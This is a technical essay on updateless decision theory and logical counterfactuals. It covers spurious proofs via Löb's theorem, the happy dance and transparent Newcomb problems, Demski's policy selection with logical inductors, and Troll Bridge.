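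In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev gives the agent a separate rule for this purpose, which he and Vladimir Nesov call "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, it takes that action. Otherwise, it finds a provable utility for each action and takes the action with the highest utility.

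Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. From the universe program alone, the system proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000. Suppose it also proved that taking one box leads to $42. Together with the $1,000,000 result, this would imply that the agent doesn't take one box. The rule would then make the agent take one box, so the system would have proved a falsehood. So as long as the system proves only truths, the agent finds only the correct utilities.

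Benson-Tilsen shows what happens without such protection. His agent also has a halting oracle, but it considers one action at a time. For each action, it checks the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first that PA proves would follow. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem it checks utility 5 first for taking the five and utility 0 first for taking the ten. The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which PA proves $P$ whenever it proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$".

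- Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the five.
- It then proves that the agent does not take the ten, and so, vacuously, that taking the ten leads to 0.
- The agent checks 0 first, so it records 0 for the ten. It records 5 for the five, and takes the five.
- PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent takes the five, then the agent takes the five".
- By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the five, and since PA proves only truths, the agent does.

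The step from "there is a proof that the ten leads to 0" to "the agent will record 0" depends on the search order. Without the search order, one could make a parallel argument that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent. In this case, the agent makes a worse choice because it knows more about itself.

Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends only on the true utility of each action and the utility it checks first. If the agent knows only the available actions and the possible utilities, it can guarantee the best choice only by checking the highest possible utility first for every action. Any action that PA rules out then appears to yield that utility, so the agent would take it, just as under Slepnev's rule. This explains why Soares and Fallenstein's search starts with the best outcome.

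Benson-Tilsen doesn't find this wholly satisfactory, since the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that can edit its own code would keep such a rule.

### How spurious proofs return

A real agent has no halting oracle, so it must stop searching for proofs at some point. An earlier version of Slepnev's agent considered only proofs up to a maximum length, but Slepnev objected that this limit was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the universe program. An agent with no limit that acts on the first suitable proof it finds may find a spurious proof before a genuine one.

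He gave an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The universe pays 5 if the agent takes action 1 and 10 if it does anything else. A helper program gives the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that no other action would do better than the one it recommends, the agent takes the recommended action. Let $X$ be the statement

> If the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it does not take action 1, it gets at most 5.

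The helper looks for a proof of $X$. If one exists, the helper finds it, and the agent accepts it and takes action 1. $X$ is then true, and its second half is vacuously true. So PA proves that if $X$ is provable, then $X$ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $X$, so the agent takes the 5 because of a valid proof.

Slepnev worried that people might build something like this helper by accident. Suppose the universe does a long calculation before paying the 10. This lengthens any genuine proof that the other action is better, because the proof has to include the calculation. The spurious proof doesn't involve the calculation, so its length barely changes. An agent that tries short proofs first, which seems a sensible way to save time, can then find the spurious proof before the genuine one.

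A commenter on Slepnev's halting-oracle post suggested that the agent could use proof length to recognise such conditionals, rejecting "if $P$ then $Q$" whenever there is a shorter proof that $P$ is false or that $Q$ is true. Slepnev replied that somebody could defeat this test by tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

A later forum post, *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, describes a case that needs no tampering. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and any other action yields 5. Since mathematicians overwhelmingly believe that PA is consistent, action 1 looks like the right choice. The agent takes it only if PA proves that doing so leads to 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Suppose the agent takes action 1, so PA has proved that action 1 leads to 10. PA can also prove that this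 proof exists, so it proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. Since the agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, PA has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that, so PA is inconsistent and action 1 yields 0.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that the agent gets 0 if it takes action 1. PA doesn't prove that action 1 leads to 10, so the agent takes action 2 for a payoff of 5. Playing chicken doesn't help because PA never proves that the agent will not take action 1. The test of proof length doesn't help either, since PA proves neither that the agent avoids action 1 nor that it gets 0.

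One could defend the answer 0, because this program would take action 1 only if PA were inconsistent. That reasoning keeps the agent's code fixed and lets arithmetic change, whereas the intuitive answer, 10, keeps arithmetic fixed and lets the agent's output change. Formal proof supports 0, but a designer asking what a different agent would receive would want 10.

### An agent that does not know its own output

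The best reply to the objection is that an agent need not know which of the statements "$A() = \pi$" are false. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians can comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, without knowing whether that supposition is contradictory. The agent also needs only to answer questions such as how a particular predictor's prediction would change if the agent's output were different, which doesn't require a theory of every impossible supposition. People seem to answer such questions fairly well.

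Dai prefers a version of this reply that does without logical arrows. The agent has a probability distribution that covers mathematical statements as well as physical ones, and it conditions on a statement of the form "source code $X$ outputs policy $Y$":

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{E} P(E \mid A() = \pi)\, U(E)$$

Dai has said in forum discussions that he needs logical uncertainty just to define what it means for an agent to condition on its own decision. The alternative is to treat "I" as a basic element of the agent's world model, which he thinks causes all kinds of problems. He finds conditioning simpler and more elegant than a causal-style graph and knows of no compelling argument for the graph, though he accepts that his approach has unsolved problems.

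Conditioning works well in the cases that are hard to draw. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, one mathematical fact determines both moves, so an agent that recognises its copy cooperates. It also cooperates with the 80% opponent, without needing an arrow, if it believes that the opponent will match its move with that probability whichever move it makes. An opponent that only roughly resembles the agent can have any degree of correlation with it.

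It matters that the uncertainty is logical. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested keeping every action possible by supposing that each copy of the agent has a small, independent chance of being replaced by a program that acts at random. If two copies would normally defect and one of them cooperates, that one has probably been replaced, while the other is probably still defecting. Cooperating therefore seems to yield close to 0 and defecting close to 1. Another contributor replied that the copies would have to randomise together, which is not very realistic. Dai's agent doesn't have this problem because it is uncertain about a single fact that both copies share.

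However, if the agent's ignorance of its own code's output removes the difficulty for policies, it also removes it for single actions. The agent can condition on "$A$ returns $a$ on input $x$" just as well as on "$A$ outputs $\pi$", and UDT 1.0 already did something similar.

The reply also requires that the agent not know it will reject $\pi$ until it has scored $\pi$. This seems easy in an ordinary decision, because by the time the agent knows this, it has usually compared $\pi$ with something better and no longer needs a score for it. But an agent that reasons about its own code may deduce this before it scores $\pi$, as Benson-Tilsen's agent shows. Then $P(A() = \pi)$ is zero and the score is undefined. Benson-Tilsen considers making the agent immediately take any action to which it assigns probability zero. He says that in one probabilistic framework for logic, this may only raise the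 probability of such actions from zero to an infinitesimal.

A small positive probability makes the score defined, but it doesn't make it right. Imagine a five-and-ten problem in which the payment for the ten depends on a long calculation that the agent hasn't finished. The agent gives probability 0.01 to taking the ten. This consists of 0.004 for taking it and receiving 10, and 0.006 for taking it and receiving nothing because the calculation comes out differently. The ten is then worth

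$$\frac{0.004 \times 10 + 0.006 \times 0}{0.01} = 4$$

so the agent takes the five. These beliefs obey the laws of probability, and the agent was right to expect that it would take the five. It never finds out what the ten would have paid. (Troll Bridge, a later puzzle, raises a similar difficulty for agents that are good at reasoning under logical uncertainty.) Soares and Fallenstein warn that conditioning on "$A() = \pi$" could bring back the troubles of evidential decision theory for this sort of reason.

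The agent's uncertainty about its own output doesn't help an observer who knows that output. An observer who has read const Low gives probability zero to its outputting High, so they can't use conditioning to find out whether High would have been better. Having no answer is still better than the proof search's recommendation of Med. Jessica Taylor has made a related criticism of accounts that rely on an agent's uncertainty about its own action. If two observers have different amounts of computing power, one may regard several actions as possible while the other knows that only one is, so they have trouble agreeing on whether the agent chose well.

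Giving the impossible option a value requires an added assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds one for agents that model themselves as part of the world. When such an agent considers an action that has zero probability under its present policy, it infers that it is in a different universe from the actual one and evaluates the action there. Game theorists usually assume that when one player deviates, the other players' policies stay the same. The framework instead lets the modeller specify how the players' policies depend on one another, and mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can then be an equilibrium. Neither player defects in that equilibrium, so their cooperation depends on an assumption about a universe in which one of them does.

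## Whether a policy already contains counterfactuals about what the agent might observe

Another objection is that the agent's own policy may already contain counterfactuals. In most problems, the agent receives only a few of the observations that its policy covers. If the room never gets warm, the heating controller's policy still has an entry for "warm", which seems to describe what the controller would do if the room were warm. If so, an agent that compares policies may avoid counterfactuals about what would happen if it took a certain action, but still rely on counterfactuals about what it would do if it made a certain observation.

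Game theorists have met the same problem, because a strategy for a game tree includes moves at positions that nobody reaches. The economist Giacomo Bonanno argues in *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) that it is hard to establish what those moves are. A strategy is usually taken to describe what the player would do if play reached each position. Under the standard theory of counterfactuals, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, that claim is true of an unreached position if the player makes the move in the possible world most similar to the actual one where play gets that far. But it is often unclear which world that is.

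One of Bonanno's examples is a game in which Player 1 can either end play at once or go on to a stage where both players move simultaneously. Game theorists can analyse it by working backwards from the last stage, or by asking what Player 2 should infer from Player 1's decision to go on. Both methods lead to the conclusion that Player 1 will end the game at once, but they give different answers about what Player 2 would have done in the later stage. Watching rational players can't show which answer is right, because rational players never reach that stage.

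Bonanno's solution is to do without strategies and describe only the moves players make and what they believe when they make them. A deliberating player believes statements such as "if I take action $a$, the outcome will be $x$", where "if" is the logical conditional. These statements are not vacuous for her, because the model requires her to regard each available action as one she might take. This seems a good way to describe players who respond to what they have observed, but it doesn't suit an updateless agent. In counterfactual mugging, what Omega pays on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails, so even when the coin lands heads, the description must include a choice the agent never gets to make.

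### The happy dance problem

Abram Demski's *The Happy Dance Problem*, which draws mainly on Garrabrant's ideas, shows how hard it is to suppose that an agent has a given policy, even without a predictor, a copy or any logical uncertainty. An agent has an even chance of finding a pile of money. If it finds the money, it can do a happy dance, but it would rather not because dancing is embarrassing. Suppose that its prior gives a probability of 0.9 to dancing if it finds money. (Demski uses 0.8, which leads to the same conclusion.)

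| What happens | Prior probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.50 | $0 |
| Money, and the agent dances | 0.45 | $900 |
| Money, and the agent doesn't dance | 0.05 | $1,000 |

Dancing has no effect on whether the money is there, so the agent should not dance. An agent that first updated on seeing the money would compare $900 with $1,000. But an updateless agent has to suppose "I dance on seeing money" without supposing there is any money.

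The simplest way to do this is to condition on the logical conditional "if there is money, I dance", which logicians call a material conditional. It is false only if there is money and the agent doesn't dance, so conditioning on it eliminates the bottom row of the table. Conditioning on "if there is money, I don't dance" eliminates the middle row instead. The chance of money is then

$$P(\text{money} \mid \text{if money, then dance}) = \frac{0.45}{0.50 + 0.45} \approx 0.47$$

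$$P(\text{money} \mid \text{if money, then no dance}) = \frac{0.05}{0.50 + 0.05} \approx 0.09$$

The agent values dancing at about $426 and not dancing at about $91, so it dances. The mistake arises because both conditionals are vacuously true when there is no money. Supposing either policy therefore eliminates only cases with money, and supposing "no dance" eliminates most of them. This makes the money seem less likely if the agent doesn't dance, although the two are unrelated.

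A commenter objected that an updateless agent would presumably never dance, so its prior should not expect it to. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem with the example, but changing the prior does not fix the method. With these payoffs, the method recommends dancing whenever the prior probability of dancing on finding money is above about 0.54. If the agent is certain that it would dance, it values dancing at $450 and not dancing at $0, so it dances. If it is certain that it would not dance, it doesn't. Its expectation is correct in both cases.

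A designer could tell the agent to pick the better of these two self-confirming expectations. Demski replies that the agent would need a further counterfactual to work out what each expectation would lead to, and that a distribution over actions and outcomes does not supply one. This approach could also fail with a predictor that simulates the agent in its own way, because the prediction might not change when the agent's expectation does.

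Garrabrant had proposed another method in *Conditioning on Conditionals*. To suppose that it dances on seeing money, the agent raises the probability of dancing given money from 0.9 to 1 and otherwise changes its beliefs as little as possible. "As little as possible" is hard to define. Garrabrant uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, but it is not symmetric, and there are several ways to apply it here.

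Garrabrant tests three of them on a case with two equally likely observations and two equally likely actions, chosen independently. Two repeat the earlier mistake. They lower the probability of the first observation from 1/2 to 1/3, because they rule out one of the four combinations and spread its probability evenly over the others. The third leaves the probability at 1/2, and he chooses it because the agent's choice of action should not affect how likely the observation is. With this version, the chance of money in the happy dance problem is 1/2 under both policies. Dancing is worth $450 and not dancing is worth $500, so the agent correctly doesn't dance.

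### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Sometimes, however, the agent's policy affects how likely an observation is, as in transparent Newcomb, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the other if it saw both boxes full.

The predictor's rule has to mention this particular observation. Suppose the rule were instead to fill the box if and only if the agent will in fact take one box. The predictor could not follow this rule with an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million but only one on seeing an empty box. So the problem itself refers to what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even when the box is empty.

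According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the most common view is that someone who sees two full boxes should take both. They disagree, and compare the problem with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which an agent is dying in a desert and a driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once she is in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, but agents who would not pay rarely get there. Many people think she should pay. Being rescued corresponds to finding the million, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares see no structural difference that would justify treating the boxes differently.

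An agent that uses Garrabrant's method takes both boxes. Let $f$ be its prior probability that the second box is full, and suppose that it takes both boxes if the second is empty. Its two policies for a full box are then worth

$$\text{take one: } 1{,}000{,}000f + 1{,}000(1-f)$$

$$\text{take both: } 1{,}001{,}000f + 1{,}000(1-f)$$

Taking both boxes is better by $1{,}000f$ dollars for any $f$ above zero. The method varies the agent's response to a full box but holds $f$ fixed, even though that response determines whether the predictor fills the box.

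Garrabrant saw this problem and suggested changing the response of every instance of the agent at once, including the one the predictor simulates. The simulated agent's response would then affect what the real agent sees. He found this unsatisfying because the agent would have to know in advance where all its copies are. A commenter on Demski's post suggested using a causal graph, in which a strategy sets how the agent's nodes respond to their inputs. This has the same difficulty, because the agent takes one box only if somebody has marked the predictor's simulation as one of those nodes.

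### Adding counterfactuals about observations

Demski concludes that a probability distribution over what the agent sees and does lacks the information to tell these problems apart. A second version of the happy dance, in which Omega leaves the money, shows why. Omega predicts whether the agent would dance on finding money, is right 90% of the time, and leaves the money if it predicts a dance. The agent's prior probability that it would dance on finding money is 50%.

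| | Money there by luck | Money left by Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Money, and the agent would dance on seeing it | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Money, and the agent wouldn't dance on seeing it | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No money, and the agent would have danced | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| No money, and the agent wouldn't have danced | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If we combine the last two rows, the columns become identical, with the same three probabilities as the original problem. A method that uses only those three numbers has to recommend the same policy in both versions. But the agent should dance only if Omega leaves the money, so any such method gets one version wrong.

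Demski's solution is to add statements of the form "money □→ dance", which represent what the agent's code does on a given input. Such an observation counterfactual can be true or false even if there is no money. The one rule is that if it is true and there is money, then the agent dances. The agent evaluates a policy by conditioning on these statements. In the lucky version, this leaves the chance of money at 0.5. In Omega's version, the chance becomes 0.9 for an agent that would dance and 0.1 for one that would not. The three methods therefore give these values:

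| How the agent supposes its policy | Luck: dance | Luck: don't | Omega: dance | Omega: don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical conditional | $426 | $91 | $426 | $91 |
| Conditional probability | $450 | $500 | $450 | $500 |
| Observation counterfactual | $450 | $500 | $810 | $100 |

Only the observation counterfactual gives the right answer in both versions. It also handles the transparent boxes, because the agent can believe that the box is more likely to be full if its code takes only that box when it sees that the box is full.

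But this method depends on the figures in the last two rows of the earlier table, and Demski says it isn't clear where an agent would get such beliefs. He finds observation counterfactuals almost as mysterious as writing down the probability of everything given each policy. He calls writing down those probabilities cheating, because anyone who does it must already know how to suppose a policy. He thinks this shortcut kept people from noticing the problem for so long.

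In a comment on his own post, Demski argues more generally that updateless decision theory becomes simple and well defined only if we assume a basic "policy" object with known probabilistic relationships to everything else. This assumption provides all the counterfactuals the theory needs without explaining where they come from. The policy nodes that Barnett and MacDermott's group put in their graphs are objects of this kind.

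The criticism applies to UDT 1.0 as well as to theories that choose whole policies. UDT 1.0 evaluates an output by supposing that the algorithm returns it on a given input. That supposition is an observation counterfactual, though it covers only one entry of the policy.

### Is "A(o) = a" a counterfactual?

Jessica Taylor and Demski debated this in a discussion of her criticism of logical counterfactuals. She had described an alternative in which there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Instead, the agent is uncertain about what it will do and can reason about its options using logical conditionals. Demski objected that the happy dance problem shows that an agent should not condition on "if $o$, then $a$", where $o$ is an observation and $a$ an action. He agreed that it would make sense to condition on $A(o) = a$, which means that the agent's program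 returns $a$ on input $o$. But he thought this was close to accepting that there are facts about what the agent would do if it observed something else.

Taylor replied that an agent deciding whether to dance should already have updated on seeing the money. Demski agreed that this avoided the problem, but he thought the happy dance still suggested that the logical conditional was the wrong thing to condition on. An agent that updates this way is also no longer updateless, and it takes both transparent boxes.

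Taylor also denied that conditioning on $A(o) = a$ involves a counterfactual. She compared it to accepting the sentence "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did." This is a conditional about what actually happened, and we can accept it because we know that somebody killed Kennedy. In contrast, "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, then someone else would have" is a counterfactual, which requires something like a second assassin waiting.

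Demski answered that a real counterfactual is one that can be true or false whether or not its condition holds. Suppose the agent in counterfactual mugging knows that the coin landed heads. "If the coin landed tails, the agent pays" is then vacuously true, and the probability of paying given tails is undefined. But $A(\text{tails}) = \text{pay}$ can still be true or false. Anyone who uses it therefore believes that there is a fact about what the agent would have done on tails, and so is a realist about such counterfactuals. A non-realist can accept that Omega calculates an answer somehow, but not that any method of calculating it is the correct one. For Demski, treating the agent as a function of its observations already builds in a counterfactual structure.

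Taylor accepted this for cases where the observation is itself a logical fact. But she said that if $o$ is a sensory input, $A(o) = a$ is a logical fact, not a logical counterfactual. A program that doubles its input returns 14 on 7 even if nobody ever enters 7, and we can work this out without supposing anything false about the program or arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly hold that what a function outputs on a given input is true "of logical necessity". Taylor added that she was not trying to avoid causal claims about the machine that runs the program, and Demski replied only "Ahhh ok".

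Taylor's argument seems right. The unused entries of a policy don't require impossible worlds, and a designer can check them by running the program on inputs it would never otherwise receive. To apply the result to a physical machine, however, she also needs to answer ordinary causal questions about which signals count as inputs and whether the machine would keep working if it received them. For example, a controller that reads "warm" because the building is on fire may not output anything.

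Demski's argument also succeeds. The two versions of the happy dance show that an updateless agent needs facts about these unused entries, and that a distribution over what the agent sees and does omits those facts. An agent that knows its own code and how the predictor uses it might work out some of them. But to compare policies, it must also suppose that an entry differs from what the code returns, which raises the objection from the previous section. If the code doesn't return "pay" on tails, then $A(\text{tails}) = \text{pay}$ is logically false however the coin lands.

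### When the observation is a logical fact

Taylor's answer does not cover an agent that learns something by calculating it. In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi, suppose Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd. If Omega shows the agent a screen reading "odd" or "even", the word is a sensory input. The agent's program returns an output for each word, whichever is true of the digit, so both entries of the policy are well defined.

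Now suppose there is no screen, the agent calculates the digit itself, and the digit is even. Its policy is meant to include what it would do if the digit were odd. But the agent's program can't receive a different digit, because it works out the digit from the definition of pi. Asking what the agent would do if a correct calculation gave "odd" means supposing that a fixed computation had a different result, which is a logical counterfactual. A programmer could insert the wrong digit halfway through, but what the agent did next might depend on where she inserted it and whether the program later checked its work.

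Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists the lack of updatelessness for computations as one of the two obstacles. Demski explains in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that thinking for longer is a kind of updating, which an updateless agent is supposed to avoid. He still thinks it worthwhile to be updateless about empirical facts but doubts that it makes sense for logical ones. He is uncomfortable treating the two so differently because he suspects there is no clean division between them. The digit of pi example gives some support to this suspicion. The agent could learn the same fact from a screen or from its own arithmetic, but what the policy assigns to the other answer is easy to interpret only in the case of the screen.

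## Estimating what policies lead to with limited computation

Before an agent has calculated a digit of pi, it can consider each possible answer without supposing anything it knows to be false. So perhaps it should choose its policy then, and do its harder thinking afterwards, as the policy prescribes.

An agent like this would not need anybody to define its policy-to-outcome map. It would estimate the map, partly by calculation and partly from experience with similar problems. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), point out that the usual assumption of an agent that knows every logical truth is unrealistic when somebody offers a bet on a remote digit of pi, and that it leads to contradictions when the environment can contain a description of the agent. (One could also assume a working theory of logical counterfactuals and build on it, as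 in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, but nobody has such a theory.)

The estimates come from a logical inductor, the betting market on mathematical statements that Garrabrant's agent uses. On day $n$ it assigns prices to arithmetical sentences, and these prices serve as probabilities, while a slow theorem prover keeps adding results. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines a logical inductor by the condition that no trader who computes in polynomial time and risks only a bounded amount can make an unbounded profit. This condition makes the prices good in the long run, but it guarantees almost nothing about the prices on any particular early day.

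### Exploring over policies instead of actions

An agent gets no evidence about an action it never takes, so a wealthy trader could keep Garrabrant's agent taking the five-dollar bill indefinitely. The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random. Traders who bet that the ten-dollar bill is worthless then lose money each time the agent takes it.

Random exploration can mislead an agent whose behaviour others predict. Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's problem many times against a predictor who knows its habits but can't foresee its random choices. If it usually takes both boxes, the closed box is empty. It earns $1,000 on an ordinary round and nothing when it explores by taking one box, so it learns that taking one box is worse. If it usually takes one box, it earns $1,000,000 on an ordinary round and $1,001,000 when it explores by taking both, so it learns to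 take both. In either case it ends up taking both boxes and earning $1,000 a round. Demski's 2017 post *Predictable Exploration* describes this fault. Random exploration teaches the agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, but in Newcomb's problem the contents of the closed box depend on what it does predictably.

Exploration causes a different problem when a predictor can foresee it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a case in which a powerful predictor rewards the agent when it explores by taking the five and punishes it when it explores by taking the ten, so the agent learns the wrong values for both.

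One could instead make the exploration predictable, but Demski sees two difficulties. If the agent can predict which action it is about to explore, it again has no sound estimate of what the other actions would lead to. And in the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who can see that the agent is about to cooperate may defect, which teaches the agent that cooperating is a mistake.

Demski proposes that the agent deal with the opponent by exploring over policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy might take the agent's estimate of how likely the opponent is to cooperate and return the agent's own probability of cooperating. A policy he calls NicerBot cooperates slightly more often than it expects the opponent to. With a margin of 0.05, an agent that expects cooperation with probability 0.6 would cooperate with probability 0.65. An opponent who recognises this policy has a reason to cooperate,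 and the agent can learn that the policy benefits it by trying it. Demski admits that simple agents based on logical inductors would defect against NicerBot anyway, and that a shrewder opponent might hold out for better terms.

The agent's ability to predict itself is a separate problem, which Demski addresses by having an earlier, less informed stage of the agent make the choice. That stage can't predict the exploration, but anyone who runs an inductor for longer can work out what the agent is about to try.

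### An early choice and a late action

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) turns this into a definite algorithm. The agent faces a long series of decision problems, numbered by $n$. Let $f$ be a function that grows much more slowly than $n$, such as the logarithm. On round $n$, the agent runs the inductor to stage $f(n)$ and uses those beliefs to choose from a set of policies, $\Pi_n$. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs at the later stage $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n$, and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor on to stage $n$ and does what the policy returns:

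$$\text{best}_n = \underset{\pi \in \Pi_n}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}_{f(n)}\big(U(x) \mid f(x) = f(n) \text{ and } \text{policy}(x) = \pi\big)$$

$$\text{policy}_n = \begin{cases} \text{a random member of } \Pi_n & \text{if the agent explores on round } n \\ \text{best}_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$A(n) = \text{policy}_n(\mathbb{P}_n)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}$ is an expectation under the early beliefs, and $U(x)$ is what the agent gets on round $x$. The formula uses $x$ in place of $n$ because the early market may not yet have priced any sentence long enough to mention $n$. If $f$ is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, the agent chooses its policy at stage 19 for every round from 524,288 to 1,048,575, including round 1,000,000. So it looks for a policy that does well on an unknown round in that range. The policy can use the true value of $n$ later.

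The set of policies has to grow until it includes the best one, but not too quickly. With too many new policies, most of the estimates would be poor, and the agent would tend to pick whichever policy it had overrated most. Demski proposes adding policies slowly enough for traders to correct this. If the chosen policy regularly does worse than its estimate, a trader can profit by betting against all the policies with estimates among the highest, without knowing which one the agent will choose.

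The formula does not remove policy counterfactuals, but it gives the agent a way to estimate them. The vertical bar in the formula means ordinary conditioning, as in Dai's version of the theory. But this agent chooses repeatedly, and because it explores, it adopts each available policy on some rounds. It can then estimate what would happen if it had policy $\pi$ on this round from what happened on the rounds when it had $\pi$. To do this, it must assume that those rounds are a good guide to this one.

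### What the method gets right

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent sometimes explores a policy of taking the ten, receives 10, and corrects any false belief about what that policy yields. Demski shows that the agent converges to taking the ten, but considers the result barely worth mentioning.

Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi requires more. Omega asks for its $100 if the digit is odd, with the same stakes as before. If the early beliefs give the digit a probability $q$ of being odd, the policy of paying is worth

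$$-100q + 10{,}000(1 - q)$$

dollars, which is positive as long as $q$ is below about 0.99. An early stage that can't calculate the digit has $q$ near one half and chooses to pay. By stage $n$ the agent knows that the digit is odd, but it hands over the money because the policy says so. It never has to suppose that a correct calculation gave a different answer, since the stage that compared the two cases didn't know which was the real one.

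The result holds only if the digit is too hard for the market to work out by stage $f(n)$. If the digit is easier, $q$ is already close to 1 at that stage and the agent refuses to pay. With a slower $f$, the result would hold for more digits, but the agent would take longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays on easier and easier sums must take crazier and crazier possibilities seriously. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very start and decide then to ignore the coin. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging. He also doubted that information divides neatly into what to ignore and what to use, and preferred to ask how the agent should react to each piece.

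Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor runs its inductor to stage $g(n)$, which is less than $n$, and fills the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent can rerun the predictor's calculation and find out what is in the box. If it then compares its actions, it takes both boxes, since that is always worth $1,000 more. The predictor can't follow all the agent's reasoning but does learn how it tends to act, so it leaves the box empty, whereas a less capable agent that couldn't foresee the prediction might have ended up with more money.

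Policy selection solves this if $f(n)$ is far enough below $g(n)$. The agent settles on a policy, the predictor has time to work out which one, and the agent learns the prediction only after that. When the agent explores the policy "always take one box", it finds the million because the predictor foresaw the exploration too, an experience it didn't get from exploring over actions. The method also adapts to the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives at least a 95% probability to the agent taking one box, then taking one box just over 95% of the time earns about $1,000,050, slightly more than always taking one. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent does best by always taking one box.

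Agents that search for proofs can't use this trick so easily, as Demski explains in a comment on *Predictable Exploration*. If the predictor reasons in a stronger formal system than the agent, the agent would have to stop searching early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's conclusions are sound. Demski thinks it very unlikely that any stopping point meets both conditions. A logical inductor probably does have such a point, because it can learn to trust a stronger system from that system's record.

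XOR blackmail, the problem with the letter about a possible scandal, must be set up so that the letter enters the agent's information at stage $n$, after the agent has chosen its policy. The predictor decides whether to send the letter by consulting a simulation in which the agent always receives one. At the early stage, the agent then compares the two policies using only information from before any letter arrives, and it converges to refusing to pay.

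In Demski's remaining example, a creator wants an agent that plants flowers but has given it an arbitrary utility function. The creator has studied the agent's code and will run it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never having existed. If the early stage doesn't yet know whether the agent exists, the case works like Agent Simulates Predictor and the agent plants. But a designer might well give the inductor some axioms about the agent, or some sense data, from the start. The early stage could then infer that the agent exists, and it would no longer have a reason to plant.

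Demski concludes from these cases that the agent recovers something like the designer's map by going back to an earlier state of belief, but that it recovers a different map at each stage. In the mugging, paying is worth $4,950 at a stage where the agent can't calculate the digit and minus $100 at one where it can. Demski says that none of these maps is the correct one, although some have most of the properties people want from a counterfactual. The choice between $\text{Env}_1$ and $\text{Env}_2$ therefore depends partly on how long the agent has been thinking, which is a more modest claim than that policy selection needs no counterfactuals.

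### Troll Bridge

Demski knew of an exception to these results when he published them, and he credits the main ideas behind it to Sam Eisenstat. In this exception, the agent can stay where it is and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10. A troll who lives under the bridge will blow it up if the agent is crossing because it is exploring, and the agent then gets 0.

Experience is a poor guide here. Suppose the agent explores on 2% of rounds and half the policies it tries involve crossing. If its best policy is to cross, it crosses on 99% of rounds and averages about 9.9 per crossing. If its best policy is to stay, it crosses only when exploring and gets 0 each time it crosses. Acting on either belief about the bridge produces evidence for that belief, so an agent that starts out expecting crossing to go badly will keep expecting that.

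By Demski's argument, a good prior does not fix this, because even an agent that starts by crossing will stop. Let $B(n)$ be the statement "if the agent crosses on round $n$, it gets 0".

1. Suppose the inductor has a proof of $B(n)$ by stage $f(n)$.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses on round $n$.
3. Then either its best policy told it to cross or it was exploring.
4. With $B(n)$ proved, the early beliefs value crossing at 0 and staying at 5, so the best policy is to stay. (This requires $n$ to be large enough for the market's prices to agree closely with what it has proved.)
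5. So the agent was exploring, the troll blew up the bridge, and the agent got 0.
6. Therefore, if $B(n)$ has a proof by stage $f(n)$, then $B(n)$ is true.
7. The agent can go through this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove $B(n)$ for every sufficiently large $n$.
8. So its best policy is to stay, and it crosses only when it explores.

As in the five-and-ten problem, the proof makes the agent reject an option, and the rejection makes the proof correct. Exploration was supposed to prevent this by letting the agent see what the rejected option is worth, but here every crossing it observes seems to confirm the proof.

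A slower $f$ only delays the result. Suppose the inductor finds the argument at stage 40. If $f$ is the base-2 logarithm, the agent would stop crossing at about round 1.1 trillion. In the mugging and in Agent Simulates Predictor, the digit or prediction can stay out of the inductor's reach in every round, because each round has its own and the calculation gets harder as $n$ grows. The argument about the bridge covers all large $n$ at once and doesn't get harder, so the inductor will eventually find it with any $f$ that keeps growing. If $f$ stopped growing, the agent might never find the argument, but its early beliefs would also never improve.

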